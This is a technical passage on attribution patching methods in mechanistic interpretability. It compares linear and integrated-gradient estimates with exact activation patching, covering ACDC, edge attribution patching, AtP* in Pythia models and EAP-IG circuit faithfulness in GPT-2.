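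Nanda concludes that the linear estimate mostly fails where activation patching also fails. This understates how often the estimate alone fails, because an exact patch can measure the effect of a saturated head, while the gradient there is close to zero. Nanda recognises this risk, and expects good estimates when an attention weight moves from 0.3 to 0.7 but bad ones when it starts very close to 0 or 1. He also expects the estimate to work best near the end of a circuit, where there are fewer nonlinear functions between the patch and the logits.

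### Comparison with exact patching

In Nanda's scatter plots, the estimates agreed well with exact patching for the outputs of individual heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns. They also agreed for whole attention layers and MLPs, but not for the first MLP or the residual stream. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, measured the agreement on 100 pairs of prompts in several models. The table gives the paper's Pearson correlations between the linear estimates and the exact effects.

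| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.195 | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 | 0.551 | 0.671 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.006 | 0.740 |

The estimates could be good for 11 of the 12 MLPs even though the correlation for MLP outputs is 0.195, because a few extreme points can greatly lower a Pearson correlation. In GPT-2 large, however, the estimates for attention outputs were also poor, so Nanda's result does not hold even in a larger model of the same family.

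His test case turned out to be an easy one. In their experiments on curvature, Zhang and Wang chose GPT-2 on this task as the case where they predicted a small error, and Pythia-410M on the same task as the case where they predicted a large one. The agreement between linear and exact effects can also differ greatly between models built for similar purposes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation between the two of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, both of which are models that control robots.

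The backup heads that take over when a Name Mover is disrupted cause a different kind of disagreement between the linear estimate and exact patching. Over the full step from one prompt to the other, they can cancel most of the patch's effect, but the slope at the start generally does not reflect this. The linear estimate can then be large, possibly with the wrong sign, for a head whose exact effect is close to zero. Nanda considers this partly an advantage, because the estimate helps researchers notice a head that looks irrelevant under exact patching.

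### Perturbation size and layer normalisation

Before each block reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and rescales the result to a fixed length. Whether a patch counts as small therefore depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a head's patch adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The new length is √101, or about 10.05, so the rescaling hardly changes. The linear estimate of the normalised vector's change in the patch's direction is then off by only half a percent. Most patches to single heads are probably close to this case, since two unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

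Patching the residual stream replaces the whole vector. Suppose the corrupted and clean streams both have length 10 and the angle between them is 60 degrees. After rescaling both to length 1, the step from corrupted to clean is −0.5 along the corrupted stream and 0.866 at right angles to it. The gradient includes the 0.866 but omits the −0.5, because slightly changing a vector's length does not change its normalised version.

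This surprised Nanda, who had expected nearly perfect estimates for the stream close to the final layer, where little remains except a linear map to the logits. He suggested treating the rescaling factor as a constant when computing gradients. In the example above, this means dividing the difference between the two streams by 10. This gives both parts of the step exactly because the two streams have the same length.

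Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this together with a second change, replacing the slope of each neuron's activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. In GPT-2 small, the correlation rose to 0.968 for the residual stream and 0.992 for MLP outputs, but it is unclear how much each change contributed. In GPT-2 large, the correlation for attention outputs rose from 0.461 to 0.965 even though they left the gradient of the attention softmax unchanged, so the softmax was probably not the main source of error there.

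The linear approximation has another problem at the first MLP, because patching its output at the repeated name may amount to swapping one word for another. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. Nanda thinks that the first MLP partly makes up for this, and that later layers use its output as the real representation of the token. A point halfway between the vectors for "John" and "Mary" doesn't represent any of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so there is little reason to expect the model to respond linearly between them.

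### Scoring a connection

To learn how heads work together, and not only which ones matter, researchers can patch the *edge* between two components. The input to a head or MLP is the sum of what earlier components have written to the residual stream, and an edge is one earlier component's contribution to one later component's input. Researchers patch an edge by replacing that contribution for the later component only, so every other component still receives the original. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head's query, key and value inputs as separate endpoints.

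Let e be the sender's output and v the receiver's input, which is the sum of all the contributions it receives. Adding a small vector to e on this edge adds the same vector to v, so the gradient for the edge equals the gradient at v. The linear estimate is therefore

Δ̂ = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂U/∂v

with the gradient taken at the clean activations. One backward pass gives ∂U/∂v for every receiver. Each edge then needs only a dot product between two vectors.

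Nanda had tried a version of this on pairs of heads. Most pairs had scores close to zero, and the pairs with large scores included known parts of the Mary and John circuit. For example, scores were large for the connections from heads that detect the repeated name to the value input of head 6 in layer 8, and from that head to the queries of the Name Movers. A connection carries only part of a component's effect, so patching it is a smaller change than patching the whole component, and the linear estimate tends to be more accurate for smaller changes.

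*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses these scores to find circuits, in a method called *edge attribution patching*. The method averages each edge's score over pairs of prompts, keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores, and removes the rest by replacing their activations with the corrupted ones. It computes all the scores on the intact model and does not update them as edges are removed, whereas methods that prune networks in rounds recompute their scores along the way.

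Syed and colleagues use a measure specific to each task as the utility, such as the logit gap. The *KL divergence*, a common measure of how far the patched model's predicted probabilities are from the original ones, would make every estimate zero. It is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Le Cun and colleagues dropped the first-order term from their pruning formula for the same reason.

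### The comparison with ACDC

They compared it with automated circuit discovery (*ACDC*), which uses exact patches. This method, from Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full set of edges and works backwards from the output. At each component, it corrupts one incoming edge at a time and measures the KL divergence from the original model. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, it removes the edge permanently and tests the next one in the remaining network. A higher τ leaves a smaller circuit.

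ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of forward passes it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues say. That is still about 32,000 tests for GPT-2 small, while the first-order approximation needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts.

They judged both methods by how well they recovered circuits that researchers had identified by hand for three tasks. The first was the Mary and John task. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the docstring task, a much smaller model with four attention layers and no MLPs fills in the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

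The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well a method recovers the circuit. The curve plots the share of the circuit's edges that the method keeps against the share of other edges that it keeps, as the threshold or k varies. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random selection would score 0.5. Edge attribution patching had the highest AUC on both GPT-2 tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the docstring task.

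An approximation to exact patching had therefore recovered two of the three circuits better than a method that used exact patches, even though the approximation's estimates were not very accurate. Syed and colleagues found that, across the edges of the docstring model, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line for predicting the exact effect from the estimate had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as they should be.

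The estimates were poor, and some were far too large, but they did not generally overestimate the exact effects by a factor of two. The fitted slope is not evidence of such an overestimate, because scatter alone pulls a slope towards zero. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the spread of the exact effects to the spread of the estimates. That ratio is 1.02, so the two were about equally spread. If the line were fitted the other way round, to predict the estimate from the exact effect, its slope would be 0.51 and, by the same reasoning, the estimates would seem too small.

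The poor estimates and the better recovery also come from different models. Syed and colleagues measured the accuracy of the estimates only on the docstring model, where ACDC with KL divergence did better than their method. They considered patching every edge in GPT-2 small too computationally demanding, so they don't report how accurate the estimates were in the two cases where their method did better. They also couldn't rank GPT-2's edges by exact effect and keep the top k, which would have shown how much the linear approximation alone affected recovery.

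A rough estimate can still be good enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones. On the Mary and John task, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.1403 for edges in the known circuit and 0.0083 for the others, a ratio of about 17. Only six edges outside the circuit had a score beyond ±0.25. The ratio was about 12 on Greater-Than but less than 4 on the docstring task. Among only three tasks, the scores separated the edges least clearly on the docstring task, the one where edge attribution patching was outperformed.

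### The concave curve

Syed and colleagues examined the edge with the largest positive estimate in the docstring model, which leads to the key input of head 4 in layer 1. They replaced its activation with a mixture, λ·e_corrupted + (1 − λ)·e_clean, and measured the logit gap as λ went from 0 to 1. The linear estimate corresponds to a straight line with the measured curve's slope at λ = 0. The measured curve was concave and ended only slightly above its starting point, far below the line.

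A concave curve lies below its tangent, so the linear estimate overstates the effect of corrupting an edge when the corruption helps the model by raising the logit gap. For example, 2λ − λ² starts with a slope of 2 but reaches only 1 at λ = 1, so the estimate is twice the true change. When the corruption hurts the model by lowering the logit gap, the estimate understates the size of the effect. The curve −λ − λ² starts with a slope of −1 but reaches −2 at λ = 1, so the estimate is half the true change.

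The other outliers that Syed and colleagues examined also had concave curves, and all of them came from the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens and their positions. Syed and colleagues suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an input the model never otherwise receives, which resembles the explanation for GPT-2's first MLP. This model has no neurons that could have bent the curves, but the softmax may also have caused some of the bending, because the curves they show are all for key inputs, which affect the output through the attention softmax.

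The edge to head 4 belongs to the known docstring circuit, although corrupting it improves the model's performance on the task slightly. An accurate estimate would have ranked the edge much lower, so in this case the error made edge attribution patching agree better with the known circuit.

### What counts as better

The choice of utility matters at least as much as the choice between exact and linear effects. Conmy and colleagues had already compared ACDC with a linear method that scores whole components by attribution patching, takes absolute values, and rescales the scores within each layer. The table gives the AUC for recovering edges.

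| Task | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, task measure | Linear component scores, task measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.821 |

When both methods used the task measure, the linear scores beat ACDC on both GPT-2 tasks, and ACDC did worse than chance on Greater-Than. When ACDC instead used KL divergence, which the linear estimate cannot use, it beat the linear component scores on all three tasks. Edge attribution patching later beat this version of ACDC on the two GPT-2 tasks.

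ACDC performs poorly with the logit gap partly because the known Mary and John circuit includes *Negative Name Movers*, heads that lower the logit of the correct name. Corrupting their edges raises the logit gap, so ACDC removes them. Conmy and colleagues recovered none of these heads with the logit gap, and with KL divergence they recovered them only at very small thresholds. Edge attribution patching ranks edges by absolute score, which keeps the Negative Name Movers near the top. Their edges scored an average of 0.311, compared with −0.091 for the edges of the ordinary Name Movers.

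The sign cannot fully explain this result. Conmy and colleagues also tried a version of ACDC that removes an edge only if the logit gap changes little in either direction, and it did even worse on this task than the version that accounts for the sign.

Another likely reason is that ACDC tests most edges after it has removed others. As in pruning, an edge's effect in the reduced network may differ greatly from its effect in the original one. In one run of an early version that maximised the logit gap, the gap varied between 1.5 and 5.0 as ACDC removed edges, compared with 3.56 in the intact model. The increases that the threshold allows can also add up over thousands of removals. The order of the tests can change the result too, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one experiment. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other.

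In that situation, ACDC keeps at least one of the two edges because it tests them in the reduced network. Edge attribution patching scores both in the intact model, so it can discard both, as with the OR gate under noising.

The known circuits are uncertain. Wang and colleagues assigned some heads to the Mary and John circuit partly by looking at their attention patterns, and called several of them "fuzzy" because they also attended to unrelated words. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. A method therefore scores lower when it finds a real connection the original researchers missed.

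A method can also have a high AUC and still keep many wrong edges. The Mary and John circuit has 1,041 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. If a method wrongly keeps just 3% of the others, it adds about 930 edges, nearly as many as the circuit contains. ACDC could be very precise at a single well-chosen threshold. On Greater-Than, one run kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

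When researchers compile a tiny transformer from a known program, they know which circuit is correct. On two such transformers, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. A ranking of methods can therefore depend on the type of patch as well as on the utility. A more direct test of a circuit is its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behavior. Later work on EAP-IG, a variant of EAP that averages gradients along a path, measures both faithfulness and overlap with known circuits.

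Syed and colleagues recommend removing most edges with edge attribution patching and then running ACDC on those that remain. On the docstring task, this recovered the circuit better than edge attribution patching alone. ACDC can remove edges whose effects were overestimated, but it cannot restore an important edge that edge attribution patching has already removed.

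## Queries, keys and neurons in Pythia

Syed and colleagues compared their rankings with circuits that people had identified by hand. Kramár and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda, used only exact effects, which they measured in much larger models.

The experiments used models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. The largest is about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. The experiments covered attention and MLPs separately. The attention components were the query, key, value and output of every head, and the MLP components were the individual neurons. Each component counts separately at every token position, so Pythia-12B has about 5 million neuron components on a seven-token prompt.

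Patching a neuron before its activation function has the same actual effect as patching it after. Kramár and colleagues patched it after the function, so that the linear estimate doesn't have to approximate the function's curve. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that the estimates had a median relative error of 35.2% for patches before the function and 4.3% for patches after it.

The utility was the next-token loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer to the clean prompt. The table lists the prompts.

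| Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Components |
|---|---|---|
| "City: Barcelona Country:" | Beijing replaces Barcelona | Neurons and attention |
| "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" | Ashley replaces the second Michael | Attention |
| A passage of ordinary text | An unrelated passage | Neurons and attention |
| 120 sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica | A third name replaces the repeated one | Attention |
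| 100 sentences about picking up an object that takes "a", such as a boat | An object that takes "an", such as an apple | Neurons |

The unrelated passages are the hardest test, because almost everything the model computes differs between them.

### The cost of finding the top components

Kramár and colleagues screen all components and then verify them in rank order, a procedure that Zhang and colleagues later used as the main baseline for their learned corrections. Let S be the cost of the screen in forward passes, and let rᵢ be the position that the screen gives to the component with the i-th largest exact effect. Finding the K largest effects then takes

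C_K = S + max(r₁, …, r_K)

forward passes per prompt pair. An *oracle* that knew the true order in advance would need only K.

Because of the maximum, one badly ranked component can determine how many passes the search takes. If a screen puts nine of the ten most important components in its first twenty places and the tenth in place 5,000, finding all ten takes more than 5,000 passes. Kramár and colleagues therefore also measured how many passes it takes to find 90% of the top components. They found that only a small minority of the top components took many passes to find.

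To give each method a single score, they took a weighted geometric mean of its cost relative to the oracle, C_K/K, over all values of K. The weights of 1/K give the ten largest effects about as much influence as the next 90, and as the 900 after those. The oracle scores 1, and higher scores are worse.

These amounts of computation can only be calculated once the true order of the effects is known. Someone who runs the procedure on a new prompt doesn't know that order and so can't tell when the search has reached the tenth-largest effect.

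### Recomputing the softmax

On the city prompts in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues plotted the true rank of every attention component against its estimated rank. The plot showed many false negatives, especially among queries and keys. For many of these, the patch changed an attention weight considerably even though the gradient before the patch was close to zero, as in the saturated sigmoid.

Their repair recomputes the softmax exactly. For a query, let wₖ be the clean attention weight on position k, and let w′ₖ be the weight that results from combining the corrupted query with the clean keys. The repaired estimate is

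Δ̂_query = Σₖ (w′ₖ − wₖ) · ∂U/∂wₖ

A head's output is the average of its values weighted by w, and patching the query does not change the values. The repaired estimate therefore uses the exact change in the head's output, so any remaining error arises after the head. Computing w′ for all queries takes about as much compute as the attention part of one forward pass.

Keys are harder, because the key at one position affects the attention of every later query. On a prompt of T tokens there are T keys, and recomputing all the attention weights for each key would take work proportional to T³. But a patch to one key changes only one score per query, and the weights on the other positions keep their proportions to each other. If the score at position t changes by d, the new weight on t is

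w′ₜ = σ(ln(wₜ / (1 − wₜ)) + d)

and the other positions share the rest as before. Writing gₖ for ∂U/∂wₖ, the contribution of one query to the repaired estimate is

(w′ₜ − wₜ) / (1 − wₜ) · (gₜ − Σₖ wₖgₖ)

Summing this over the queries takes compute proportional to T² for all the keys together. The repair for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

Suppose a query puts a weight of 0.98 on position t and 0.01 on each of two others. Let g be −1 at t and 0 elsewhere, so attending to t reduces the loss. A patch to the key lowers the score at t by 5. The ordinary linear estimate of the increase in loss is 0.098. The formula for w′ₜ gives a new weight of 0.248, so the repaired estimate is 0.732, more than seven times larger.

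On the city prompts, this repair accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components. It changes nothing for values and head outputs, which don't pass through the head's own softmax.

Kramár and colleagues also worked out how to apply the idea to edges but did not test it. Neurons can be saturated too, so for an edge that ends at a neuron, they would estimate the change in the neuron's input and then recompute its activation function exactly. For edges that end at queries and keys, the correction multiplies the computation by up to (T + 1)/2, because each sender changes the query or key differently and needs its own softmax.

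### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component's output can affect the logits directly through the residual stream and indirectly by changing the outputs of later heads and MLPs. The two effects can have opposite signs, for instance when later heads compensate for the patch.

Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the exact total effect is 0.05. The linear estimate is usually less accurate for the indirect effect because that effect passes through more nonlinear functions. If it overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, giving −0.9975, the component's estimated total effect is 0.0025, a twentieth of the exact value. An underestimate of 5% would give a total of 0.0975, about twice the exact value, but this would only move the component up the list.

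Kramár and colleagues deal with this *cancellation* by running the backward pass again for every layer, each time setting the gradient through one layer to zero. They call the method *GradDrop*. In each of these passes, the estimate leaves out any effect that runs through that layer. If Δ̂_ℓ is the estimate without layer ℓ and the model has L layers, the component's score is

score = (|Δ̂₁| + … + |Δ̂_L|) / (L − 1)

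The divisor is L − 1 because leaving out the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

Suppose a model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example runs through a single later layer. Leaving out that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, and leaving out any of the other 22 layers, not counting the component's own, gives 0.0025. The score is (1.00 + 22 × 0.0025) / 23, or about 0.046, compared with the original estimate of 0.0025. The score would be the same if ten layers shared the indirect effect equally, as long as each path ran through only one of them.

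The score is close to the exact effect of 0.05 by coincidence. It would still be 0.043 if the two effects cancelled perfectly and their estimates were exact. GradDrop ranks components higher when they have large opposing effects, whether or not their net effect is large, and exact patching is then needed to distinguish the two cases. Kramár and colleagues argue that GradDrop will seldom create large false positives, because a score far above the original estimate requires a lot of cancellation.

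As evidence that cancellation was the problem, they divided the direct effect by the total effect, which gives 20 in the example. For the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose ranks were most wrong before GradDrop corrected them, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well, but the third does not support it. A ratio of 0 means that the neuron had no direct effect, as is always the case at positions before the last token. Two indirect effects may have cancelled instead, but the ratio cannot show that.

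GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many passes if they share their common steps. In Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, even the shared version takes as much compute as roughly 37 forward passes. This is little compared with a search through thousands of components, but it raises the relative cost substantially because the oracle finds the largest effect in one pass. A method with GradDrop can therefore have a worse overall score even when it avoids a long search for the last few components.

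The method also helps less when researchers average over many prompts. Whether two effects nearly cancel depends on the prompt, so a component that the estimate misses on one prompt pair usually gets a reasonable estimate on others.

### Comparison with other searches

*AtP\** is the linear estimate with both repairs. Kramár and colleagues compared it with the plain linear estimate, brute force, and three methods that patch many components at once.

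The brute-force method patches components in random order. On average, it has to patch about 91% of 5 million components to find the ten with the largest effects. For sets of many prompts, Kramár and colleagues used a better version that first tries each component on a few prompts and then concentrates on the components with the largest average effects.

*Subsampling* patches random subsets of components, including each with a 1% or 3% probability. It estimates a component's effect as the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. This works if components' effects roughly add up, because the contributions of the others then cancel out over many subsets.

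The *blocks* method divides the components into fixed groups, patches each group as a whole, and then searches the groups with the largest effects. With groups of 250, the 5 million neuron components form more than 20,000 groups, so the method needs more than 20,000 forward passes before it can search inside any of them. A *hierarchical* version repeatedly splits large groups into three smaller ones. If only one component had any effect, this would find it among 5 million in about 42 passes. In a real model, many components have some effect, and effects of opposite sign in the same group can cancel out, so the search may miss them.

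From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, all three methods beat brute force, and the plain linear estimate beat all three. The comparison probably favoured the group methods, because Kramár and colleagues tuned those methods' settings for the lowest relative cost, while the linear estimate has no settings to tune. The repairs improved the ranking further, although the initial computation for GradDrop sometimes outweighed its benefit.

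The linear estimate was only somewhat less effective on the two unrelated passages. This is encouraging, since Nanda had argued that the estimate works because well-chosen prompts differ so little. But one pair of passages is weak evidence, and measuring exact effects took so much compute that Kramár and colleagues could test only a few prompts and one model family.

On the 120 sentences about names, AtP\* agreed notably less well with exact effects when patching by denoising than by noising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for this. Using a difference in logits instead of the loss as the utility changed the results little.

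The AtP\* paper recommends AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, it suggests keeping only the softmax repair for attention components and using the plain estimate for neurons. For whole layers, it more tentatively suggests ordinary patching if the number of forward passes is manageable.

### A bound on what the search missed

A researcher who verifies only the top of the list may miss a large effect further down. Kramár and colleagues estimate how large a missed effect could be by patching random subsets of the unverified components. Patching one subset tests thousands of components at once, so this takes far fewer passes than patching each component separately.

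For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't, as in subsampling. Let D be the absolute difference between the averages and s its standard error. Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, then gives an upper limit for the component's effect:

θ = D + c·s

The constant c depends on the confidence level and is about 3.1 for 99.9% confidence when there are many subsets. If D is 0.01 and s is 0.02, the limit is about 0.07. Four times as many subsets would halve s, and the limit would fall to about 0.04 if D stayed the same.

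The largest θ among the unverified components is the bound for all of them. The threshold doesn't need to be stricter, as it normally would when testing so many components, because the researcher claims that every effect is below the bound, and wrongly claiming this is no more likely than wrongly claiming it for a single component whose effect exceeds the bound. The resulting bound is conservative. Among a million components with no effect, the largest D would be around five standard errors by chance, so the bound at 99.9% confidence would be around eight.

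Kramár and colleagues tried this diagnostic after setting aside the 1,024 components with the highest AtP\* scores. In a test on one pair of prompts, the bound revealed the largest missed effect fairly early. In a test on a set of prompts, there was no large missed effect, and the bound kept falling as they patched more subsets. For a set of prompts, the diagnostic took much less compute than verifying the 1,024 components on every pair, which would take about 123,000 forward passes for 120 pairs.

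The test's confidence level is valid only if the averages are roughly normally distributed, which Kramár and colleagues say was generally the case when they checked. They suggest a bootstrap, which resamples the measured effects, as a more reliable but more demanding alternative.

The assumption that effects add up is harder to defend. A 1% subset of 5 million neuron components contains about 50,000 of them, so each component's effect is measured in a network that is already partly corrupted. If components interact in pairs, the expected difference for a component is its own effect plus p times the sum of its interactions with all the others, where p is the chance of inclusion. For example, if a component has an effect of 0.05 and an interaction of −0.005 with each of 1,000 others, then with p = 0.01 the interactions contribute −0.05 and cancel the effect. Using more subsets would make the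 estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. A smaller p would reduce the bias, but each component would then appear in fewer subsets.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the bound applies only to the effects of single components, so it cannot rule out two components that back each other up, like the inputs of an OR gate. Over a set of prompts, it also applies only to average effects. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that had a real effect on just one clean prompt, for example because they responded to a particular name, and averaging makes such components look unimportant.

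### Errors further downstream

Zhang and Wang object that repairs like these are local, because they find that most of the error comes from the network's response downstream of the patched component. When they tested AtP\* in Pythia-410M, it reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, but it reduced the error for neurons patched before their activation functions only from 35.2% to 33.8%.

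This test provides little evidence about the original method. Zhang and Wang had no official code and wrote their own version, and they describe both repairs differently from Kramár and colleagues. They describe GradDrop as suppressing the gradients of components that move to a different region of their activation function, whereas the original leaves out one layer at a time. They also measured the outputs of heads, but the original softmax repair applies only to queries and keys, so it could not have changed the estimates for those outputs. Kramár and colleagues had also avoided the large error for neurons by patching them after the activation function.

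The two findings are compatible. A head's output has no nonlinear function applied directly to it, so any error in its estimate has to come from further downstream. A patched query or key passes immediately through a softmax, where Kramár and colleagues found most of their false negatives.

The objection still holds for components other than queries and keys. Suppose an early head's output determines which name a later head attends to, and the later head already puts almost all its attention on one position. Patching the early head's output could move that attention to the other name, but the gradient through the later softmax is close to zero, so a first-order estimate would largely miss the effect. The softmax repair does not apply, because the patched component is neither a query nor a key. GradDrop doesn't help either, because it can reveal a large effect that another effect cancels,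 but here the gradient captures hardly any effect in the first place.

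## Averaging gradients along a path for circuits and sparse features

The softmax repair and GradDrop take their gradients at one end of the path from the original activation to the changed one, so they can miss an effect that begins further along it. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient at several points along the path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced the method to divide a prediction among the features of an input, but it also works for internal activations.

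### Using more points

Since the exact effect equals the average slope along the straight line from a to a + δ, integrated gradients estimates it by sampling the slope at m points t₁, …, tₘ:

Δ̂ₘ = (1/m) Σₖ ∇U(a + tₖδ)·δ

The linear estimate is the case with a single point at t = 0. If the points are evenly spread, the average approaches the exact effect as the number of points m grows, so the only error comes from using too few points. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass, so compute is proportional to m.

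The table applies this to the saturated sigmoid, where z moves from 6 to 0 and the exact effect is −0.4975.

| Number of points | Position on the line | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | −0.0148 |
| 2 | Start and halfway | −0.143 |
| 2 | Start and end | −0.757 |
| 5 | Start and every fifth of the way, without the end | −0.349 |
| 5 | Middle of each fifth | −0.498 |

Five well-placed points are almost exact, but five points that include the start and leave out the end recover only 70% of the effect.

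### Moving many components at once

Integrated gradients wastes compute on a single component, because one forward pass with the patch in place gives the exact effect. The method saves compute only if the same few passes are used for thousands of components, which requires changing those components together. The gradient for one component then also depends on how far the others have changed, so the average no longer converges to the effect of changing that component alone.

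The AND and OR gates from the comparison of noising and denoising show the difference. Under noising, both inputs of the AND gate, A and B, fall from 1 to 0. The gate's output is AB, so its slope with respect to A is B. B averages ½ along the path, so the estimated effect of A is −½.

| Gate and patch | Exact effect of A alone | Linear estimate for A | Path average, A and B moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
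| AND, noising | −1 | −1 | −½ |
| AND, denoising | 0 | 0 | +½ |
| OR, noising | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| OR, denoising | +1 | +1 | +½ |

Using more points would not change the last column. The averages for A and B add up to the effect of changing both inputs, which is −1 under noising and +1 under denoising. The averages are wrong estimates of the effect of changing one input, but they detect both inputs of both gates in either direction, while single patches miss half of them. This may help with finding circuits, since testing a circuit means knocking out many components at once.

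Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, move the whole input. Their method, *EAP-IG*, combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. The score of an edge is then

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · (average of ∂U/∂v over the blends)

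where e is the sender's output and v is the receiver's input. With m blends, this takes m forward and backward passes for all the edges together, plus the passes that record the activations.

Blending the inputs causes a further error, because activations inside the model don't change in proportion to the input. Suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1, the activation is a = x², and the utility is U = a². Changing a from 0 to 1 raises U by exactly 1. The slope of U with respect to a is 2a, or 2x², and its average over evenly spaced values of x approaches ⅔ as the number of blends grows. The estimate therefore approaches ⅔ too, whereas evenly spaced values of a would give the correct value of 1.

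Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, avoid this error by blending the activations themselves, one place in the model at a time. They can process components in parallel if none feeds into another. These components can still interact further downstream, like A and B, so moving them in the same pass again gives each a share of their joint effect. The method needs a separate set of passes for each place in the model, so the compute grows with both the model's depth and m.

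### Circuits found with EAP-IG

Averaging gradients along a path makes KL divergence usable as the utility. Its gradients are all zero in the unpatched model, but generally not at a blend of the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose the divergence grows as ct², where t goes from 0 at the clean prompt to 1 at the corrupted one. Its slope, 2ct, averages to c, which is exactly the divergence at the corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues used five blends, including the clean prompt but not the corrupted one, which would give 0.8c. Underestimating every component's effect by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking.

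Hanna and colleagues compared the plain method with EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They also measured the exact effect of patching each edge, to see how good a circuit built from the true scores would be. To build a circuit, they started from the logits and repeatedly added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit so far. They then corrupted all other edges and rescaled the circuit's performance to get its faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model on the clean prompt and 0 matches the full model on the corrupted prompt.

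| Task | Example | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | The Mary and John sentences | Both methods level off at about 0.6, while exact scores soon exceed 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Both methods exceed 0.8, but exact scores do better in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG is about 0.1 higher in small circuits |
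| Capitals | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 higher at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | The plain method fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" | At 2,000 edges, the plain method is halfway to full faithfulness and EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches it |

EAP-IG with the task measure did at least as well as the plain method on every task. The plain method failed worst on subject–verb agreement, partly because it missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP. Without that edge, many heads in the circuit had no connection to the input. Hanna and colleagues removed such heads, which left circuits of 100 or 200 edges empty. Nanda also found the linear estimate unreliable at the first MLP.

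EAP-IG also tended to do better in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Hanna and colleagues tested faithfulness on these models with only 100 examples per task and had no exact scores for comparison.

Better estimates of the individual effects explain only part of the improvement. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects than the plain method's did, with Pearson correlations above 0.8 on every task. But its average error was only slightly smaller, and it ranked the full list of edges less accurately. It agreed better with the exact ranking on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

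On the category task, EAP-IG with KL divergence found more faithful circuits than the exact effects did. Errors in estimating single effects would not normally produce such an improvement. It possibly arises because EAP-IG moves all the components together, as in the gate example, whereas the exact effects come from patching one edge at a time. Hanna and colleagues did not test this explanation. They warn instead that the circuit may perform well because it leaves out heads that reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

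Three blends gave about the same faithfulness as fifty on the three tasks where Hanna and colleagues varied the number, though two were not enough on Greater-Than. Integrated gradients on inputs usually uses between 20 and 300 blends. In a separate comparison on all six tasks, averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, without any blends, matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. Marks and colleagues' version, which blends activations, did about as well as EAP-IG but took longer.

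These experiments also cast doubt on overlap with a known circuit as a measure of success, since a circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still lack an essential connection. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest plain circuit that contained at least 90% of the heads and other components in the hand-built Mary and John circuit. Its faithfulness was zero, and the corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached only 51%.

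### Sparse features

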